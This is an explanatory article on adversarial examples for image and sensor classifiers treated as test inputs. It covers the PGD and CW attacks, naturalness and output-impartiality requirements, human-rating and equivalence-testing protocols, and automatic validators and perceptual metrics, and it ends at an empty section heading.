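# Natural-looking and output-balanced adversarial examples for image and sensor models

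## Adversarial inputs as tests, and what is asked of them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually with an optimisation procedure, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known case, a program changes the pixel values of a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, often by too little for a person to notice, and the classifier then labels it as something else. Early papers treated this as a puzzle about neural networks, and many later ones treated it as a security problem. Software engineers also use such inputs as tests, much as they give malformed data to an ordinary program to see where it fails.

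Making an image classifier fail is fairly easy, but finding failures that are worth a developer's time is harder. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) set two requirements for a test suite (the set of inputs that a tester runs together) besides making the model fail. The inputs should look like something the model could encounter (naturalness), and the model's predictions should spread over the possible outputs rather than concentrate on a few (output impartiality).

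### Scores, seeds and the size of a change

An image classifier is a function, written h below, from a list of numbers to a list of scores. CIFAR10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so h takes 3,072 numbers, which testers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. It returns ten scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Such a model always predicts one of its classes, even when the image belongs to none of them. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures that returns the name of an animal when given a picture of a car.

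Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss L, a number that is large when the correct class has a low score. The calculus that gives each weight's effect on the loss also gives each pixel's effect, so an attacker can hold the weights fixed and change the pixels to increase the loss.

An attack starts from a seed image x with correct label y. It adds a change δ, which has one number for each pixel value, and the result x + δ is the candidate adversarial example. Researchers mostly measure the size of δ by its L∞ or L2 size. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ. The two measures can rank a pair of changes in opposite orders. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR10 image by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of about 5.5, while switching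 one value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 on both measures.

A perturbation budget, ε, caps the change to any one input value. Harel-Canada and colleagues used budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The largest allows every value to change by almost a third of the range between black and white.

The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that the model gets wrong, or one minus its accuracy on them. This rate includes seeds that the model got wrong even before they were altered. For a model with 93% accuracy, that is about seven seeds in a hundred, so a careful tester drops them first. An attack is untargeted if any wrong output will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "dog" for an image of a cat.

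### Two standard attacks

Most of the evidence on these requirements involves two attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which carries the names of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. In the form that Harel-Canada and colleagues use, PGD tries to solve

maximise over δ:  L(h(x + δ), y),  subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The goal is to make the model as wrong as possible about the seed's label without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The program computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit (the "projection"), and repeats. It may start from several random points within the limit, since a single run can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

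CW turns the problem round:

minimise over δ:  α · L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖∞,  subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here L is a different loss, which falls as the model's output moves away from the correct label, so this attack minimises its loss while PGD maximises its own. The constant α sets the trade-off between fooling the model and keeping the change small, and the constraint keeps all n pixel values in the legal range. CW has no ε, so the size of the change results from the optimisation instead of being set in advance as in PGD. This makes PGD more convenient for testers who want to compare models at equal distortion. CW also has a confidence setting, which steers the solver towards examples that the model misclassifies by a wide margin. There are also versions for L2.

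The PGD and CW objectives both include a term for error and either limit or penalize the size of the perturbation. Neither has a term for whether the result resembles a photograph that a camera could take or, in untargeted form, for which wrong label the model outputs. A test suite made with either method may look natural or have outputs spread well across labels, but only as a side effect.

### Naturalness and its neighbours

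Naturalness is how closely an input resembles those the model could receive in use. The literature includes several similar concepts, and it is easy to measure one and report the result as another.

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. A valid input can still be unnatural, and their example is a digitally modified picture of a dog, which may remain recognisable as an animal while looking extremely unrealistic. An input can also be natural but invalid. If users of an animal-identifying app actually upload pictures of cars, those pictures are natural inputs for that model even though they are invalid.

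Label preservation concerns whether the right answer stays the same after an input is changed. People rarely label the output of test generators (programs that produce new test inputs meant to expose errors), so the generators reuse the seed input's label, on the assumption that a small change cannot have altered it. But if a generator closes the left side of a handwritten 3, the result is a valid, natural-looking 8. The model answers "8", the label on file is still "3", and the tester records the correct answer as a failure.

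Imperceptibility depends on how the altered image compares with its seed, and naturalness on how it compares with the world. A street scene with rain added looks different from its seed at a glance but may be entirely natural. Imperceptibility is also not the same as a small L2 or L∞ size. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that sliding a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in either norm.

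Sources disagree on whether to call a photograph natural if it has been altered in a way nobody can see. Harel-Canada and colleagues chose attacks with an L∞ limit partly because these can generate natural examples. Riccio and Tonella object that pixel-level corruptions of this kind hardly occur in the real world unless the camera malfunctions. The two positions use different senses of the word. A person who looks at the picture finds nothing odd, but no lens or weather would have produced that exact pattern of changes. Human raters can judge only how the picture looks. They cannot tell from it whether the input could occur, because that depends on the sensor and the place where it will work.

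### Output impartiality and its origin

Suppose a tester takes ten seeds from each of ten classes, attacks all hundred, and the model labels ninety of the results "frog". The attack success rate is high, but the tester has mostly learned how to make this model output "frog" and very little about its other errors. Output impartiality is how evenly a model's predictions on a balanced test suite are spread over the possible outputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues score it from 0 to 1 with an evenness measure borrowed from ecology.

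Harel-Canada's 2019 master's thesis, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, which shares its title with the later paper, gives the fullest argument for the requirement. It builds on Pei and colleagues' finding that different classes are associated with different patterns of active neurons, and on Ilyas and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples work by introducing faint features of other classes. If so, the logic that a test exercises depends on the class the model predicts, whatever the true class. A test suite in which every prediction is "frog" would exercise one family of patterns, a suite with two predicted classes would exercise more, and a suite with predictions split evenly across all classes would exercise the most.

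This is plausible, though it relies on the predicted label to summarize what happened inside the network. The score is also ambiguous. The tester computes it from the model's predictions, so a concentration of "frog" predictions may reflect a defect in the suite (the attack found one easy route and took it a hundred times) or a real tendency of the model (it predicts "frog" whenever an image is murky), and the score alone cannot distinguish the two. A high score doesn't guarantee any failures either, because a model that labels every seed in a balanced suite correctly produces perfectly even predictions. Impartiality is therefore informative only alongside the attack success rate.

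Harel-Canada and colleagues distinguish output impartiality from fairness, since the two are easily confused. Fairness concerns a model's bias with respect to sensitive attributes of people, such as gender or race, whereas output impartiality concerns how evenly the model's predictions are spread across labels, including labels such as "frog" and "lorry". A test suite of portraits could produce an even spread over "smiling", "frowning" and "neutral" while nearly all the errors fell on one ethnic group.

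The idea that a test suite should provoke varied outputs is older than its use on neural networks. Alshahwan and Harman applied it to conventional software in *Augmenting test suites effectiveness by increasing output diversity* (2012) and developed it into a criterion called output uniqueness, the subject of their *Coverage and fault detection of the output-uniqueness test selection criteria* (2014). The criterion favours tests whose outputs differ from those of the tests already chosen, and it needs no access to the program's code. Alshahwan's *Output Diversity as a Test Selection Criterion* summarises a trial on six web applications in which output uniqueness found 92% of the real faults found by branch coverage, which requires tests to take each fork in the code, plus a further 47% that such code-based techniques had missed. This is decent evidence for ordinary software, but it does not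 necessarily carry over to classifiers.

One obstacle is that uniqueness measures register only whether two outputs differ. *Test Set Diameter* (2015), a paper on the diversity of test inputs, describes Alshahwan and Harman's measures as essentially binary for this reason. Such measures may be enough for a web application, which can return an enormous number of different pages. But ten well-chosen tests can produce every label of a ten-class classifier, and in a suite of 100 tests, the other 90 could all produce the label "frog" without lowering the count. A measure for classifiers therefore has to consider the proportion of tests that produce each label. Work on conventional software has moved in the same direction. The tool in *Output sampling for output diversity in automatic unit test generation* produces many unique outputs by making the distribution of outputs uniform.

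Harel-Canada called the measure "output diversity" in 2019, presented it as new, and did not cite Alshahwan and Harman. The 2020 paper renamed it "output impartiality" and credited output uniqueness as the inspiration. The makers of earlier test generators had already stated naturalness as a goal. The new step in 2020 was to score naturalness and output impartiality alongside the attack success rate on the same suites, as a check on neuron coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a suite activates above a set threshold. Raising it seldom improved any of the three measures.

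### When the requirements apply

Harel-Canada argues that an unrealistic test loses its value even if it reliably makes the model fail. For functional testing, which checks whether a system does its job on the inputs it will receive, this follows almost directly from the definition of the failure rate. The failure rate in use is an average over the inputs that occur, so an input that never occurs contributes nothing to it.

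A natural adversarial example does not estimate how often the model fails on ordinary images. The generator kept the example because the model fails on it, so a 60% attack success rate on lifelike images does not directly measure that frequency. Gilmer and colleagues point out that plain test error is the best unbiased estimate for the distribution that supplied the test set. A natural failing input does show that a plausible failure exists and what it looks like.

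Output balance is less closely tied to real use than naturalness is. Real inputs rarely come in equal numbers per class, so a balanced test suite is deliberately unrepresentative. The tester gives up realistic proportions to cover the different ways a model can be wrong. A tester can consistently require both natural-looking images and balanced outputs, but the two requirements serve different purposes, and a tester may want only one.

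A failure on an unnatural input can still hint at failures on natural ones. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer et al., 2019) presents empirical and theoretical evidence that adversarial errors and errors on randomly corrupted images are two manifestations of the same phenomenon. Cameras produce noise, so a model that fails under PGD may well fail on grainy pictures too. The tester can check this easily by running the same seeds with realistic noise.

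Security testing assumes an attacker, who may not care how the input looks. Riccio and Tonella consider generators that alter raw pixels more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. How much an attacker cares about appearance depends on the system, and Gilmer and colleagues classify the possibilities by what the attacker can submit.

| What the attacker can submit | Case | What the input must keep |
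|---|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | The authors found no compelling case | Everything a person can see |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Pirated stream of a boxing match | The match; viewers put up with odd cropping |
| Anything that seems real to a person | Disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera while guards watch | An unsuspicious look |
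| Anything that carries a payload | Spam, malware | The advertisement, or the working program |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Nothing |

Only the disguise case strictly requires natural inputs, and it involves no seed. For spam or a stolen phone, a tester who insisted on natural inputs would filter out the attacks that matter. Impartiality is also a poor criterion for the stolen phone. The thief wants one output, "owner", so a suite that spreads its failures over many identities mostly produces failures the thief can't use. A targeted attack fits that threat better.

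The small-change rule behind PGD and CW fits the empty case in the table more closely than any other, which is awkward for the field. The usual justification for the rule is that an attacker could subtly alter a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow down in the wind, so cars have to cope with missing ones anyway. A fallen sign is a perfectly natural test input, unlike the subtly altered one. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence by Madry and colleagues, then the best available on handwritten digits for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered only the background, by large amounts. The digits stayed legible, and the defended model got all of them wrong. A cruder attack, drawing a line at random across the digit, took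 a median of six tries to produce an error.

Their most pointed example is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images and waits for a mistake. Many defences against small changes raise the error rate on ordinary images, so they make this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this in the same paper. He argues that the standard test set need not reflect deployment, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. He would weight errors on ordinary images and errors under attack by how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison he made with Kannan and Kurakin, a defended model was worth having only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow's version is probably more useful for building a test suite, because it gives the team a number to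 debate instead of a general worry about attackers. Under either view, the team has to write down what inputs it expects and who will supply them.

A team first decides whether its tests need natural-looking inputs, errors spread across many outputs, or both. A team that tests a wildlife-camera classifier for everyday errors needs natural images and will want mistakes across many species, while a team that guards a face lock may need neither property. The team then measures its existing test suite against the requirement it chose. If the suite falls short, the team looks for the cause, which may be the budget, the attack's objective, the seeds or the model itself. The team generates new inputs last, because a generator aimed at the wrong requirement will produce failures the team can't use.

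## Judging naturalness with human raters and automatic validators

Before a team blames the model for a failure, someone has to look at the input that produced it. The team usually pays outside raters to look at many images, and what it learns depends on what it asks them.

Asking raters "Which of these classes is it, if any?" gives evidence about validity and label preservation. Asking "How natural does this look?" comes closest to measuring naturalness, though each rater decides what "natural" means. Asking "Has anybody altered this picture?" measures whether people can spot the attack, which is different from naturalness. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed protocol for this last question, and its instructions tell raters to mark greyscale pictures and pictures with dead pixels as modified. But night cameras produce greyscale pictures and ageing sensors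 have dead pixels, so a team testing a model for such a camera would have to rewrite the instructions to avoid throwing away inputs it should keep.

### A protocol for asking people

The protocol is for unrestricted attacks, which ignore the perturbation budget and recolour, retexture or redraw the image instead. With no ε to limit the change, people have to check whether the result still passes for a photograph. Fazlija and colleagues start from a seed x that the model classifies correctly and require three things of the altered version x′:

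- people most often give x′ the same label as x;
- the model gives x′ a different label;
- |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating on a scale from "modified" to "real" and Δ is a tolerance.

The average for x is taken over the collection that supplied the seeds, so old, badly lit photographs are compared with similar photographs rather than with an ideal of photorealism.

Raters come from Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. Because most of these attacks work through colour, raters first read five colour-vision plates, and a single mistake excludes them. They must then pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. The authors edited these practice pictures by hand so that raters don't learn the marks of a particular attack in advance.

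Each remaining rater scores 106 pictures, one at a time, on a five-step scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). Fifty pictures are unaltered, 50 are altered by one attack, and six are attention checks. Three of the checks are badly corrupted pictures that anyone should call modified, and three contain a written instruction to choose a certain answer. A rater who fails two checks is excluded. The session takes about 18 minutes, and a full study of one attack costs about £215 at £9 an hour.

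In the first experiment, the screens cut 128 recruits to 74 eligible raters. Seventeen failed the colour test, although all had declared normal colour vision. Some of them were probably just inattentive, since many who failed never chose the "I don't see a digit" option.

The unaltered half of the pictures is essential because a rating for altered images means little without the rating that the same people gave to real ones. Across the six main experiments, real photographs averaged only +0.59 to +1.03 out of a possible +2, presumably because people who expect edits start to see them in real photographs too. The average was lowest when the real photographs were shown with a subtle attack and highest when they were shown with a garish one.

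To decide how many raters they needed, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random subsets of 50 people from each of their first three rater pools. In every subset, the mean rating of real photographs stayed within 0.2 of the full pool's mean, so they settled on 50 raters per attack and a tolerance of 0.2. This is a little optimistic because the pools held only 61 to 74 people, so the subsets overlapped heavily, and fresh groups of 50 would vary more. The tolerance also reflects how much the ratings vary between subsets, not how much visible oddness a tester can accept. A team can choose a different tolerance, provided it does so before seeing the data.

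Fifty raters are enough to judge how natural an attack's images look on average, but not to judge each image. For one attack, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 altered images, fewer than two per image. A team that wants to throw out individual bad tests needs several raters per image, which requires fewer images or a larger budget.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show likeness

Suppose the altered images score slightly lower than the real ones, and a standard significance test returns p = 0.4. The test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and a large p means only that the data failed to overturn it. The team therefore can't conclude that people could not tell the two sets apart. The sets may be alike, or the team may have asked too few people to detect a difference. With only five raters, the test could easily return a large p even if the altered images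 did look less natural.

An equivalence test reverses the burden. It starts from the assumption that the gap is larger than the tolerance, and the data have to refute that. Fazlija and colleagues use the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). Write d for the mean rating of the real images minus the mean rating of the altered ones. The two assumptions to refute are

d < −0.2  and  d > 0.2

and the team may claim likeness only if it rejects both at the 0.05 level. In practice this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

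The two tests can disagree, as two hypothetical cases show. If d is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.20, the interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.48. The standard test finds no significant difference, but the gap could easily be twice the tolerance, so the result is inconclusive. If d is still 0.15 but the standard error is 0.02, the interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.18. The difference is now highly significant, yet the two sets are equivalent for the team's purposes.

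Some people are more suspicious than others, so 50 ratings from one person are not independent. The protocol therefore estimates the gap and its uncertainty with a linear mixed-effects model, which accounts for who rated what.

### Seven attacks, judged by people and by GPT-4o

The seeds were 2,966 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The authors removed pictures with watermarks, borders, filters or more than one labelled object, and kept only those that the target model classified correctly and confidently. The target model was a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on attacked images to withstand changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value.

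| Attack | How it alters the image | Attack success rate | People: altered | People: real | Gap | GPT-4o: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colourisation model | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | −1.41 |
| NCF | Recolours regions from a library of realistic colours | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | −1.50 |
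| DiffAttack | Changes the internal code of a diffusion (image-generating) model | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | Samples images that are close in meaning to the seed and fool the model | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | +0.50 |
| ACA | Searches a diffusion model's internal space | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | −0.63 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | Built against other models, then tried on the target | 4% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 | not rated |

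The first six experiments used 346 raters, and the last added 50. No attack passed the equivalence test. Failing that test does not by itself prove a difference, but the p-values for "d > 0.2" were practically 1, so the opposite one-sided test would give a value near 0. The data therefore do show gaps above the tolerance of 0.2, and the smallest gap is five times that size.

NCF fooled the model most often, but people spotted its images most easily. The two attacks that people found hardest to spot almost never fooled the model. Newer methods did not reliably look more natural either. SemAdv, the simplest of the seven, produced more natural-looking images than the more elaborate cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack.

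These results are probably worse than they would be for an ordinary classifier, because small changes don't fool the hardened target and the attacks had to make big ones. The authors suggest this as one reason their cAdv and NCF images look stranger than the samples in the papers that introduced those attacks. They also suggest that those papers may have picked flattering samples.

Raters in this protocol do not say what the image shows, so their answers do not test whether the original label still applies. This matters most for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. When a model's prediction differs from the original label on such an image, that label may no longer be correct, so the model may not have made a mistake. With NCF, people can spot a wrongly coloured lizard and probably still recognise it as a lizard, so a model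 that misclassifies it has made a real mistake, but on an image it may never be given in practice.

Fazlija and colleagues also gave the rating task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, for under $5 per full set of 2,966 pictures. It put 96% of the real photographs on the "real" side of the scale. It put 89% to 95% of the images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack on the "modified" side, but only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. On average it rated AdvPP's images as more likely real than modified, while people rated them as more likely modified. A model like this can cheaply reject an obviously bad attack, but a "real" rating from it is weak evidence that an image looks natural, because it failed on the images that people also found hardest. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one may do better, but a team would have to check that against human ratings of its own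 images.

### Painted cars and the conditions of viewing

Some attacks change a physical object instead of an image's pixels, for example by painting a pattern on a car so that a detector misses it. Researchers often call these attacks natural or stealthy. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks and found that 20 made this claim. Eleven of the 20 offered no experiment to support it, and only five had asked people to judge the attacks.

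To check the claim for vehicles, they rendered cars in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one of five published attack patterns, an ordinary decorative paint job or no pattern. The painted car is a clever control because it separates looking unusual from looking attacked. They showed every version against two backgrounds, in two levels of light, and from eight pitch angles, four yaw angles and three distances, for 2,688 images in total. Each of 126 participants viewed 320 images for 2.5 seconds each, rating the naturalness of each image from 1 to 5 after viewing it. Every image got at least ten ratings.

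The plain simulated car averaged 3.93 out of 5, and the best attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. Because even the plain car scored about a point below the maximum, a tester working with rendered scenes should compare attacks with 3.93 rather than 5.

Choosing favourable light, angle and distance raised naturalness by up to 35%, whereas building the pattern from a better picture raised it by about 8% at most. UPC, which paints camouflage, looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but less natural at 10 metres and at some yaw angles. Comparing attacks from a single favourable viewpoint can therefore produce a ranking that changes at other distances or angles. Li and colleagues recommend reporting naturalness under several conditions.

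A detector that misses a painted car has failed even if raters find the paint unnatural, because anyone can paint a car and the car was really on the road. A security team can use the rating to estimate how likely a bystander is to notice and remove the pattern, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the failure counts.

### When people also get the attacked image wrong

The standard justification for small-change attacks is that a person would still classify the altered image correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR10. They trained a classifier that set a new record for robustness, then attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes versions of PGD. The perturbation budget was 8/255, about 0.03, which is less than a third of the smallest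 budget that Harel-Canada and colleagues used. The classifier got 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked test images right and 2,629 wrong. It gets only 93.68% of unaltered images right, so the attack probably didn't cause roughly 630 of those errors.

Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and later labelled the unaltered versions. Their accuracy averaged about 64% on the attacked images, about 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4, used as a fourth judge, was 44% accurate.

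Raters guessing among ten classes are sometimes right by luck, so the authors needed a rule for deciding which images still showed their labelled class. They called an image valid if two of its four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this fairly lenient rule, 727 of the 2,629 images (28%) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed what the image showed, for example from a horse to a dog. The other invalid images did not clearly show anything.

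So more than a quarter of the model's recorded failures were not clearly errors. Without the invalid images, its accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction is probably slightly too large, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the failures. Some of the 7,371 images that the model got right may also be invalid, and removing those would lower the figure. Bartoldson and colleagues also acknowledge that three raters from their own team are a weak basis for a human benchmark.

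Attacked images seem more likely to mislead people when the target model is robust. A fragile classifier can be fooled by faint patterns that people ignore, but a robust one responds to features closer to those that people use, so an attack has to alter those features. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which attacked images misled people more easily if the attacked network had first been made robust. In a study by Elsayed and colleagues, images made against ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look. A team that hardens its model and regenerates its tests should therefore recheck the labels, even if the perturbation budget stays the same.

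### Two validators that learn from the training set

Human ratings are slow, so software engineers have built automatic validators. The two best-known ones, DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) and SelfOracle, rely on a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers (the means and variances of a probability distribution), and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Developers train the pair on the same images as the classifier under test, so it rebuilds an image more accurately the more that image resembles the training set. The validators differ mainly in how they decide that an image has been rebuilt too badly.

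DAIV needs an anomaly set, a collection of images that clearly don't belong to the task.

1. Its decoder returns a mean and a variance for every pixel. DAIV combines the reconstruction error and the variance into a fidelity score R, which is high for familiar images.
2. The tester computes R for ordinary images and for the anomaly set.
3. The tester tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure, a score that balances missed anomalies against false alarms.
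4. DAIV rejects any new input whose R falls below that threshold.

SelfOracle needs no anomaly set. Its decoder returns a plain image, and the tester measures the reconstruction error e for each training image. The tester fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to those errors by maximum likelihood. Then the tester picks an acceptable false-alarm rate α and solves for the threshold θ:

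P(e > θ) = α

For example, if α is 1%, θ is the point with 1% of the area under the curve to its right. SelfOracle rejects inputs with an error above θ.

### How validators and people judged five test generators

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement on images from five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of a seed image. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations work inside a generative model, so they can produce images quite unlike the seed. DeepJanus converts a digit into vector outlines, bends them and converts the result back into pixels. The tasks were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 failing inputs for each digit task, starting from the class "5", and 20 for ImageNet, starting from "pizza". DeepJanus was not used on ImageNet because no vector model exists for pizza photographs.

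On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 220 people sorted images into classes or marked them as outside the task. Two people judged each image, and the study dropped images on which they disagreed. The last column below is the product of the previous two, and gives roughly the share of logged failures that were errors on a recognisable image of the original class.

| Task | Generator | Valid: DAIV | Valid: SelfOracle | Valid: people | Label kept, if valid | Valid with label kept |
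|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
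| | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The validators approved 84% of the generated inputs on average, but an approved input may not keep its seed's label. Sinvad's house numbers passed both validators and looked fine to most people, yet only about 8 in 100 were still fives. Many of the failures logged on the rest may be correct answers, as with the 3 that became an 8. A tester can still use some of these images by comparing the model's output with the raters' label instead of the seed's. If people see a 1 and the model outputs "7", the failure is real.

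Even DLFuzz, which adds slight noise, kept the label in only half of its SVHN images. The cause may be the house-number photographs themselves, which are small and blurry and sometimes include a neighbouring digit, rather than the noise. The study's tables don't show how often people misread unaltered house numbers, so a tester should include some unaltered images. The two raters also disagreed on about a quarter of the SVHN images and on half of Sinvad's ImageNet images. Dropping those images probably makes the generators look better than they are, since images that raters disagree on tend to be harder to recognise.

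The validators that Riccio and Tonella tested agreed with people less often than a program that approved every image would have. The paper reports 78% agreement and calls this a good match, but its counts add up to 914 images on which both raters agreed, and those raters called 819 of them valid. Approving everything would therefore have matched people on 90% of these images, while SelfOracle matched them on 81% and DAIV on 70%.

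Testers need a validator to catch invalid images. Of the 95 invalid images, DAIV caught 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of the images they caught were DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, which look nothing like the colour photographs in the training set. The validators rejected practically all of these house numbers, including 46 that people could read. Among the 65 invalid images outside this group, DAIV caught ten and SelfOracle none.

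SelfOracle performed worst on DeepXplore's MNIST images. It rejected 60 images that people could read and approved all 18 that they could not. Real MNIST digits have a pure black background, so a slightly grey one raised the reconstruction error. Some of DeepXplore's brightness changes had left the image almost entirely black or white, which is probably easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because all 18 unreadable images had lower errors than any of those 60 readable ones.

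On ImageNet the validators had the opposite problem. The training images are so varied that the autoencoder learned to reconstruct almost any texture, and both validators approved every image, including Sinvad's incoherent patchworks. DAIV's anomaly set of celebrity portraits didn't help, because portraits share edges, skin tones and lighting with ImageNet photographs. The fidelity scores of the two sets therefore overlapped, and no threshold separated them well. Riccio and Tonella advise choosing an anomaly set that differs in these low-level features as well as in subject. They also suggest training validators on slightly noisy images so that they stop flagging grey backgrounds as anomalies.

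They counted a validator as matching human raters when the numbers of images each approved did not differ significantly and the odds ratio was below 1.43. With 20 images per generator, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, a weakness that equivalence tests fix. The perfect ImageNet scores, for DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations, came from batches in which people rejected nothing, so they show only that the validators can approve natural images, not that they can reject unnatural ones.

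A team that still wants to use a validator should first have people mark a sample of its generated images as valid or invalid. The sample needs enough invalid images to measure how many the validator catches. Neither DAIV nor SelfOracle checks whether an image's label is correct, so people have to check the label for any failure the team plans to act on.

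## Scoring naturalness automatically

People can rate a hundred images in an afternoon, but a test generator can produce tens of thousands overnight. Teams that want to score every batch usually use a metric from research on image compression or image generation. Some of these metrics compare each altered image with its seed, some compare the whole set with a reference set, and some use no reference.

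| Score | What it compares | Better value |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Each image with its seed, in small windows of pixels | Higher |
| LPIPS | Each image with its seed, through a network's internal features | Lower |
| Inception Score | Nothing; it uses the labels that Inception gives the images | Higher |
| BRISQUE, NIQE | Nothing; they use local brightness patterns | Lower |
| FID | The set with a reference set, through the mean and covariance of Inception features | Lower |
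| KID | The set with a reference set, through similarities between Inception features | Lower |
| CMMD | The set with a reference set, through similarities between CLIP features | Lower |

Inception is an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

### Comparing each image with its seed

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two versions of an image window by window. Suppose a window has mean brightness μx and variance σx² in the seed, μy and σy² in the altered image, and covariance σxy between the two. Then

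SSIM = (2μxμy + c₁)(2σxy + c₂) / [(μx² + μy² + c₁)(σx² + σy² + c₂)]

and the program averages the result over all windows. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the constants are usually c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009. They keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas.

SSIM can distinguish changes that have the same L∞ and L2 sizes. In a window with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, adding 0.1 to every pixel gives an SSIM of about 0.98, while adding 0.1 to a random half of the pixels and subtracting 0.1 from the others gives about 0.68. In a smoother window, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the second change gives only about 0.15. This fits what people notice, since a slightly brighter photograph looks normal while speckle stands out, especially in a clear sky. Like the L∞ and L2 sizes, though, SSIM can change a lot when a finely textured picture shifts by one pixel.

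LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by their features instead of their pixels. It runs both images through a network trained on ImageNet, takes the activations at several layers and rescales them to unit length at each position. It then computes the weighted squared differences between the two images' activations, averages them over the positions and adds up the results from all the layers. The weights were fitted to people's choices about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original.

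Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four generators in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, using LPIPS as one of four measures. They warn that simple distance-based measures often miss what people perceive. LPIPS partly addresses this, but like SSIM it measures closeness to the seed rather than naturalness, so a faint pixel pattern gets a better value than realistic rain.

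LPIPS depends on a neural network, so adversarial images can distort its scores. An attack on one network often disturbs others too, so an invisible change can produce a large LPIPS distance. An attack that includes LPIPS in its objective can also find visible changes that keep the distance small.

### Scores without a reference

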